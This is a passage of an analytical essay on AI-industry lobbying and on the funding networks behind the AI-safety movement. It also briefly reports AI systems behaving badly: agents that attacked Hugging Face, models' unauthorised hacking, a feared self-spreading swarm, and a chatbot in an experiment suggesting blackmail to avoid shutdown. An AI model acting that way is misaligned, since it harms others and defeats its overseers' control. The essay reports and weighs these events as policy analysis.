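| RAISE Act | Welcomed the final version | Criticised an early version, welcomed the final one | Did not endorse; trade groups that represent it opposed | Did not endorse; an alliance it co-founded campaigned against it |
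| Federal pre-emption | Asked for it in 2025 | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, circulated a bill overriding several in 2026 | Asked for it in 2025 | Supported limits on state laws |

SB 1047 is the best test of the theory that large companies want strict rules to keep small ones out. The bill would have applied to the most expensive models, and three of the four companies fought it. Supporters of the theory could reply that the bill would not have protected large companies from competition, because its $100 million threshold spared most start-ups. But then it is hard to see what the companies had gained by frightening legislators. Google and Meta had also done much less than OpenAI and Anthropic to spread the warnings, so their lobbying mostly shows that large companies dislike rules that bind them.

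OpenAI's early record fits the theory better than its later record. In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate committee for a new agency to license the most capable models, as Stigler would have expected of a market leader. But Altman also said the rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies, and two years later he told another Senate committee that it would be disastrous to require government approval before a release. Neither a wish to keep rivals out nor fear of the technology easily explains this change, since OpenAI was still among the leaders and the technology was growing more powerful.

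OpenAI's public statements also differed from its lobbying. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world to call for global regulation, TIME reported that his company had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act. In a document it sent them in 2022, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The company could consistently want rules for superintelligence and lighter ones for the products it was selling, but officials who heard only the speeches would have been misled about what it wanted.

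SB 53 probably added little to Anthropic's compliance costs, because the company already published a safety framework. Supporting the bill did it more harm politically. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. Amodei has since said that the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. If someone else confirmed this, it would be good evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings, but Amodei made the claim while defending the company against critics.

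Anthropic's response to the RAISE Act reflects less well on the company. In June 2025 Jack Clark, one of its founders, objected that the bill was too broad and that its fines could threaten smaller companies. A lab trying to shut out small rivals would be unlikely to raise that objection. But the bill at that time covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, so concern for small companies was a poor reason to oppose it.

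### What 17 policy experts saw

Most discussion of regulatory capture in AI consists of accusations. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues tried to find out what the companies were doing. They held 17 interviews in January and February that year with congressional staff, academics, grant-makers and think-tank researchers in the United States and Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

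They define capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and was caused by industry influence. On this definition, lobbying isn't capture if it fails or if the resulting law is good. This makes the charge harder to prove than critics tend to assume. Whether a licensing system for powerful AI would harm the public depends partly on how dangerous powerful AI is, and nobody can determine that by looking at who profits.

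Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 expert interviews. Direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Ten interviews covered influence on academics through funding and access to computers, and nine covered companies' control of information, usually by withholding it. Seven mentioned the social or intellectual status of technology executives, and seven the media. One interviewee said officials might adopt an executive's views to be near "the cool tech CEO".

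Most of the company arguments that the experts described were against regulation, although warnings of extinction could still be a form of agenda-setting. Companies told officials that rules would make America lose its race with China, or that safety and innovation were in conflict. Most interviewees who worried about regulatory capture expected it to produce weak rules, or none. Only three talked about companies using policy against competitors. One of them, an economist, thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

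According to a former congressional staffer, a large company may also want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to catch up while it spends nothing more. Anthropic's support for laws that require published safety frameworks fits this description, but a company that had adopted a practice because it thought the practice was right, and wanted others to adopt it too, would behave the same way.

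Wei and colleagues also found that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy, though the US had very little AI policy at the time. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common any of this was, and they took place before the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53. Only four interviewees named donations as an important channel of influence, but most people who followed the 2026 elections would now call them important.

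### Amodei asks for a slower race

The argument intensified greatly in September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

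Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. An agreement on speed was harder because American competition law restricts deals between rivals about how they compete. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said whoever wins with AI wins. According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces". The White House later published an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated steps similar to his own plan for embedded evaluators.

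Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, had already replied to the essay in more detail. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier. But he told them to stop asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that would replace product liability, which lets people sue over harm a product causes. He also questioned whether METR, the non-profit Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, was independent of Anthropic.

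An example with invented numbers shows why both a cartel and a frightened company might want such a deal. Suppose two labs can each spend $10 billion to build a stronger model, and that if only one does, it takes $15 billion of profit from the other.

| | The other lab waits | The other lab builds |
|---|---|---|
| This lab waits | No change | Loses $15 billion |
| This lab builds | Gains $5 billion | Loses $10 billion |

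Building pays better than waiting whatever the other lab does, so both build, and each ends up $10 billion worse off than if both had waited. An enforceable truce would save each of them that money even if AI were completely harmless, and it would be worth even more if AI might kill everyone. Sacks is therefore right that a cartel would want antitrust relief. But to follow his advice to stop voluntarily, each company would have to accept the outcome in the top right-hand corner of the table, and a sincere company might refuse for the reason Amodei gives.

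Anthropic also had more to gain from a joint slowdown than most companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares. If everyone slows down together, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also dismissed the idea of a slowdown in 2023, when Anthropic was behind, arguing that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. But a wish to protect a lead can't explain his interest in cooperation between labs in 2017, when OpenAI was behind Google.

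Erickson argues that the essay's omissions reveal Amodei's motive. Large companies can absorb the fixed cost of an audit more easily than start-ups, Erickson writes, while liability grows with what a product does, and Amodei didn't mention liability. Erickson is right about fixed costs, but they burden start-ups only if the rules cover them. Liability can also fail in the case Amodei fears most, because nobody can collect damages from a bankrupt company, or after a catastrophe that leaves no courts.

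Critics who want more regulation also distrusted the plan. Karpf asked whether the industry should police itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for thinking no regulation was needed, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in private

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it would turn proposals Anthropic had advocated since June into law. The draft is a rare example of the rules a frontier lab wanted when it didn't expect the public to read them.

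The draft, last edited on 29 September, would have the Department of Commerce regulate the most powerful models. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that outside evaluators would assess those models every 180 days and that a federal court in Washington could suspend one for an initial 45 days. The draft includes a revenue test of $500 million. But it counts a model as "frontier" if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the amount in SB 53, so it would cover more developers.

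The draft set a high bar for stopping a model. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

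The angriest response came from people who share Anthropic's stated fears. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. Hashim quotes a lawyer who predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits.

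The Commerce Department would also have had to persuade a court that owed no deference to it or to the evaluators. The court would have had to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI legislation, noticed that the draft didn't tell the court to consider how leaving the model unblocked would harm the public. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

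Both bills would override the main state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. But Hashim thought the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on what to do when a model escapes containment.

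Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, defended the company's draft bill in a post reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the draft didn't include everything the company hoped to see in law, that its thresholds came from California's existing rules, and that courts should guard against abuse of a power as large as halting a model. He also promised to narrow the language on state laws. Mowshowitz replied that courts can weigh harms against benefits when a chemical leaks, but some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so the government has to be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards.

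After the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic had a particular reason to fear that power. Mowshowitz writes that the government had also shown, with Anthropic's Fable 5, that it could take down a model without any formal procedure. Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious administration that had targeted it. A sincere believer in the danger could want that protection, but the draft also gave it to every other lab, including any that Anthropic considers reckless.

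This is the best evidence in the dispute that Anthropic's interests influence what it asks for. But the company's draft was in important respects lighter than a bill already before Congress, so it doesn't support the theory that Anthropic frightens legislators to get heavy regulation. The draft also fits badly with Amodei's essay from a few weeks earlier. Cimino's explanation, that the pacing ideas were too new to turn into legal language, may explain what was missing, but not why the draft limited what a court or a state could do.

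Calvin also listed other conduct that he found hard to reconcile with the company's warnings. He cited a letter to Congress, later walked back, in which Anthropic blamed its models' unauthorised hacking on misconfiguration and said it wasn't evidence of misaligned goals. He also cited a revision of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped commitments to slow down or stop on its own. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's long reply. In it, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the letter and the draft bill better, and defended the revised policy as necessary flexibility.

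He answered with a list of acts that he said had hurt Anthropic far more than Calvin's examples had helped it, including its work on SB 53, strict limits on biology questions, a delay to a model called Mythos and its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these hurt the company substantially, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The letter to Congress fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic exaggerates danger to win regulation, because in it the company played down a frightening incident.

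### The November plan

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The essay outlined a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and would let the government block risky training. He still opposed a general pause, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

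These proposals would restrict Anthropic more than the October draft would have. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, self-improving AI is central to the company's business plan. A compulsory wait would set back the leading lab as much as any other, but it might also preserve that lab's lead if everyone had to wait equally long. That depends on whether companies that are behind could use the time to catch up, which can't be determined from a short outline.

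Opponents repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Axios reported that Sacks made this charge against the plan, and *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (The Patriot Post, 2026), a conservative commentary, asked who would benefit most from the rules. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

The essay's timing may have been political. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have joined calls for a bill. A company that expects a law has good reason to offer its own version early, whatever it believes about extinction. While Trump can still veto a strict bill, a chief executive can also propose one with little risk of having to follow it. How hard Anthropic's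 lobbyists work for the speed limits next year will be better evidence of its motives than the essay.

### Rival money in the midterm elections

Money from the AI industry went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of *super PACs* (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light national rules and opposes most state laws on AI. Its main early donors included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The network promised more than $100 million when it announced its launch in August 2025. Public First Action supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

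The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to figures from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) summarised in *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of that on the race of one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed and Public First supported. Bores had written the RAISE Act as a member of New York's state assembly. He lost the primary in June.

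Both sides were more cautious in the autumn. By late October, only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to competitive general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, so the public record may not show where all the money went. A watchdog says this routing broke disclosure rules.

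This spending is hard to reconcile with a plan by the whole industry to frighten Congress into regulating. Andreessen Horowitz, which backs start-ups, has an obvious reason to fight a law that might one day burden them. Brockman's donations are more surprising if large labs want barriers to competition, because those barriers would protect OpenAI. He gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but in the same year that OpenAI endorsed its employees' letter on pacing, his money helped defeat a legislator who had written a safety law.

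Anthropic's $20 million gift doesn't show which motive it had, because a company would support candidates who favour rules whether it wanted those rules to hurt its rivals or feared AI. The sum was small for Anthropic, which raised more than 4,000 times as much in its share sale. But the gift set the company against an administration that was already hostile to it, which was a bigger risk than losing the money.

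### Capture, belief or both

There is little evidence that AI companies warn of danger so that strict rules will shut out small competitors. The clearest evidence for it is Altman's request for licences in 2023, but he later opposed the idea. Most of the laws in question exempted small developers, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the strictest American one.

There is much better evidence that the companies try to weaken rules that would bind them, including OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, the requests for federal pre-emption and the court procedure in Anthropic's draft. These efforts count as capture, as Wei and colleagues define it, only if they succeed and leave the public worse off. They also make it harder to explain the warnings as cynical, because a company that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to tell legislators that its product might kill people. The version of the theory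 that has held up best is that a company might do so anyway to seem responsible and help draft the rules.

Amodei's case for pacing, the evaluators inside Anthropic and the company's donation to Public First are consistent with both sincere belief and self-interest. Amodei's interest in cooperation when his employer was behind, and his proposal to slow the self-improving AI that Anthropic's plans depend on, fit sincere belief somewhat better. The leaked draft fits self-interest better. Fear may explain why Anthropic asks for regulation at all when most of its rivals have resisted it, and commercial interest may explain much of the detail in what it asks for. The company's response to a bill that would let officials stop one of its models before a court has ruled would be a good test of which motive is stronger.

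## Do a few funders coordinate the AI-safety movement?

A senator who wants to know whether AI is dangerous might ask the technology fellow in her office, look up a survey of researchers and read a specialist news site. According to the strongest version of the claim about funders, one donor may have helped pay for all three, so the senator mistakes a single opinion for a consensus. The same few donors also pay for much of the research that finds alarming behaviour in AI models, the courses that train new researchers and the groups that propose policy.

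Shared funding can make sources less independent than they look. Suppose the senator starts with a 5 percent estimate of catastrophe, and each of the three sources is three times as likely to report a danger if it is real as if it is not (the numbers are invented). If the sources reach their conclusions separately, their three reports multiply the odds by 27, and her estimate should rise to about 59 percent. If all three only pass on their donor's opinion, the reports multiply the odds by only 3, and her estimate should rise to about 14 percent. Treating the reports as independent would then make her estimate too high, even if the donor were completely sincere.

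### Funded fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving two years later, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists some of the offices. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay such salaries.

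The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowships. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023) that Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme but left him to run it, and that fellows and their hosts set their own agendas. Horizon says it refuses money from donors who want particular policies. But in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

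Lazzaro is only partly right to describe the influence as covert. *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, a page on the website of Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, lists $2,869,940 for the first group of fellows to work on AI or biosecurity policy. Anyone could look that up, but a legislator reading a fellow's memo had no particular reason to. The fellows' effect is also hard to measure, because offices that already worried about AI were more likely to want a fellow.

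### The "doomer industrial complex" and the "blob"

In November 2025 Sacks, then at the White House, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried of the failed exchange FTX. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt considers the movement "top down". Sacks is a venture capitalist who wants light regulation, so he has a reason to prefer this explanation.

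His main evidence was a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money". Both figures appear in Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025, which also gives 40 percent for Canada and 36 percent for the Netherlands. American donors have not run a billion-dollar campaign in the Netherlands, so people must be able to become that wary for other reasons. In another objection to Roytburg, Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, argued that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears these donors pay to spread.

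Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) broadened the accusation on 21 September, while Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside AI companies was in the news. This work of advocacy, from a group that campaigns against online censorship, describes a loop in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power.

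Parts of the loop exist. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, a news site about AI, and its grant supported Redwood Research when Redwood helped investigate the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. But nobody has to organise a loop like this, since each participant can have its own reason to take part. Much of the foundation's other evidence consists of associations between people and organisations. The foundation points out, for example, that an adviser to a 2023 OpenAI grant programme had once suggested ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's posts, and that METR, which evaluates AI models, works with the RAND Corporation, which gets federal money. Neither fact bears on whether anyone invented or exaggerated the danger of extinction.

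### How much of the money comes from one donor?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the most complete recent figures. Manifund, a grant-making platform in the same field, warns that many of the numbers are guesses based on public information. The table leaves out the four funders that expect to give the least in 2026.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
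|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $15 million | $40 million |
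| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | Not listed | $100 million |
| Lightcone Commons | A new pooled fund with several donors | None | $45 million |

Coefficient supplied about 72 percent of the $566 million that Manifund lists for 2025. That $409 million includes an $85 million fund that isn't only for AI, and without that fund Coefficient's share would be about 67 percent. The list omits what companies and governments spend on their own safety research, and some money may appear in it twice.

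American competition officials measure this kind of dominance by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. They consider a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. The 2025 funding figures give a total of about 5,400. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, Coefficient's share will fall to 54 percent and the total to about 3,300, because several other funders are growing even faster.

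Some of these funders share the same donors. Of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, Tallinn is providing $34 million and Moskovitz $29 million. Both men are also paying into Lightcone Commons. Coefficient, however, is no longer just one couple's foundation. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that more than $200 million of Coefficient's 2025 giving came from other donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total giving across all causes that year at over $1 billion.

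Sacks's figure of $1 billion over many years is therefore plausible, but already out of date. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, says the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new research organisation, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years.

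FTX's charitable Future Fund started in early 2022 and had committed about $160 million to several causes by that September. FTX went bankrupt in November, and its estate tried to recover some of the grants.

### What the donors own

The donors' investments are a better reason for suspicion than the size of their grants. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, announced in May 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic). About 85 percent of the money in Manifund's 2025 list therefore came through funders with a link to Anthropic's first investors. FTX later invested $500 million in Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) reports that this stake brought in $884 million for the exchange's customers.

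Funders and labs also have family ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic himself. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed on the page announcing the grant that he lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. This unusually frank disclosure lets outsiders allow for the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

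Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Critics in the movement have told him that his investment looks like an endorsement of Anthropic and makes it harder to speak against the company. But his grants don't seem intended to protect his shares. Manifund lists his priorities, which include speed limits on AI, liability laws, committees with the power to veto projects, and off-switches, all of which would bind Anthropic too.

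In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures would by default give any shares they buy in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that nobody can say their policy grants protect an investment. The rule does not cover shares that Moskovitz bought himself.

AI-safety organizations have different rules about whose money they accept. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions* found that METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, that Epoch AI does accept money from labs, and that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from lab employees. The article also discloses that Coefficient pays for most of Transformer's work. Epoch AI's *Funders* page names every donor of $70,000 or more. FAR.AI's backers include a fund that the labs' own association supports, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over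 $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

These conflicts are about to become much larger. In March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the pledges of its seven co-founders were worth $37.8 billion. The Bull Moose Project counts exactly that sum as "committed" by the effective altruist network, so its figure seems to consist of these pledges. The founders have not promised the money to AI safety, and a lot of it may buy malaria nets. But even a small part would transform the field, and the groups that evaluate Anthropic's models would then have an indirect interest in its share price. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* adds that if AI shares fell, the budget for checking on AI companies would fall too.

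### Paying video makers

Campaign groups have also begun to directly fund media about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course in Berkeley for people who already make popular videos. During the course, at least 60 percent of their posts had to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean jobs as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects since the previous year, and its application form mentioned a budget of $100,000 a month.

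ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew only about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026. One video that it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of the science show *SciShow*, but the show's co-creator, Hank Green, still told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

Exaggeration attracts attention whether or not a donor asks for it. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he used a detail from Anthropic's paper to change "blackmail" to "murder" in the title. It then reached 10 million views. People who saw only the title would have got a distorted idea of the experiment, even if Spartz was sincere.

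Concern about AI risk can't have come from paid videos, because the movement turned to them late. Its donors had spent most of the previous decade trying to persuade universities, governments and companies. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who now work on AI safety, found that the public still ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI.

### Open, undisclosed and secret coordination

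Donors can coordinate openly by pooling money and publishing their grants and aims. They can also coordinate without telling the people they hope to influence. In a conspiracy, the members also agree in secret on a purpose they conceal.

| Kind | What is on record |
|---|---|
| Open coordination | Shared funding rounds, pooled funds, and public lists of grants and priorities |
| Undisclosed coordination | Anonymous donors and grant advisers, large grants missing from public lists, and a limit on some conservative grants that few applicants knew about |
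| Conspiracy | No known document or witness |

Open coordination is common in philanthropy, including among people who think talk of extinction is a distraction. The Packard Foundation, for example, gave $2.3 million to Humanity AI, a joint fund that several foundations set up to give civil society more influence over AI.

Most of the examples of undisclosed coordination are small. Two of the twelve people who advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its 2026 grants are anonymous. Coefficient announced its $160 million grant to Resolution in a post but has not listed it in its public database. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but had not published a list of them by November.

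A limit on conservative grants is evidence that a donor's preferences influence which messages the public hears, though it concerns party politics, and the people involved argued about it on a public forum. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about its funding. When readers asked about conservative groups, he confirmed that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI. He added that other donors were willing to pay and that good proposals were scarcer than money. A critic replied that such a limit discourages people from starting these groups in the first place.

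While defending itself against Musk's lawsuit in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company or its plan to restructure, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. It wanted to know whether Musk was secretly backing them. Encode's Nathan Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about California's SB 53, and that he did not hand them over. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, so it was fair to ask who funded its work.

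Encode and the Midas Project both said that Musk had not funded them. The Future of Life Institute had taken his money, but that had been public since 2015. OpenAI's subpoenas don't seem to have produced any evidence that Musk directed these groups. This is weak evidence against a conspiracy among donors in general, because OpenAI asked about Musk, not Moskovitz or Tallinn, and did not get everything it asked for.

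The collapse of FTX exposed other private papers. In a 2023 lawsuit, the exchange's new managers described a memo between Bankman-Fried's brother and an officer of the FTX Foundation. It discussed buying the Pacific island of Nauru and building a shelter so that effective altruists could survive an event that killed most of humanity. The memo wasn't specifically about AI, and it reflects badly on the movement. But people who had invented the danger of catastrophe to persuade the public would have had little reason to discuss a shelter in private.

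### A community that produces its own experts

A group can look coordinated because its members learn from the same teachers and read the same websites. Political scientists call a network of recognised experts with shared beliefs and policy aims an *epistemic community*. Peter Haas, who did most to develop the idea, applied it to the scientists who pressed governments to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Those scientists were right, so calling a field an epistemic community doesn't discredit it.

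Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues applied the idea to AI safety in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They examined online forums and career advice, AI forecasts, safety research, and prize competitions to see how people in the field recruit one another and decide what counts as knowledge. They found that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student might encounter the arguments on a forum, get career advice from someone who accepts them, enter a competition funded by a sympathetic donor, and take a job with people who followed the same path. Members then carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and government.

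This is good evidence of how a belief can spread and become firmly held without anyone planning it. But the study is an interpretation of selected places where the community is most active, so it can't show how many people changed their minds there or how many already agreed when they arrived. It also doesn't compare AI safety with another young field. Researchers on climate or biased software share forums, funders and values too, so without a comparison it is hard to tell how unusual AI safety is.

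Later evidence suggests that this closeness harms the research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers, donors and lab staff who live and work in the same few neighbourhoods, and sometimes share homes or marry. It quotes a group of scientists who warned that a small set of overlapping authors may read too much into signs of "rogue" behaviour in AI models. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. Only one person checked the papers, and with such a small sample the true share that cite one could be as high as 28 percent, which would still be low for a field whose findings legislators use.

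Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more ambitious argument in *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in the same journal issue as the study by Ahmed and her colleagues. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and promise a utopia created by superior minds. They place people who race to build artificial general intelligence and people who fear it in the same tradition, since both groups think it will decide humanity's future. Torres was a longtermist before becoming a fierce critic of longtermism.

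Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Tallinn and DeepMind's founders moved in the same circles before there was an industry, and the fear of superintelligence and the wish to build it developed together. In that sense, a shared set of ideas shaped both the labs and their critics, and this history explains some things that funding doesn't.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in a 2023 essay that the label treats very different people as a single movement and works much like a conspiracy theory. Hughes is a left-wing transhumanist, so he was defending his own side. Ozy Brennan made a related case in *Asterisk*, a magazine with close links to effective altruism. An explanation that covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop superintelligence, and Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up, can't predict which of them will warn the public. Even if these views descend from eugenics, that shows little about why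 people hold them now. Many prominent people who worry about extinction, including Hinton and Bengio, came to that worry through their own research, long after making careers outside these movements.

### Which came first, the money or the worry?

Early concern about AI safety came before these donors' grants, which suggests that they did not manufacture it. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, well before any of them funded work on AI. Karnofsky, who later built the largest funder, published a long critique of that institute in 2012 and declined to recommend it to GiveWell's donors. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, was also somewhat sceptical of the subject when he arrived more than a decade ago.

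Some people who already believed in the danger went on to work for the funder. Muehlhauser ran Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Open Philanthropy, and he says he has thought since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like present conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. His career fits a selection effect, in which believers go to work for the funder, much better than it fits a donor buying opinions, because he held his view before he had grant money to distribute.

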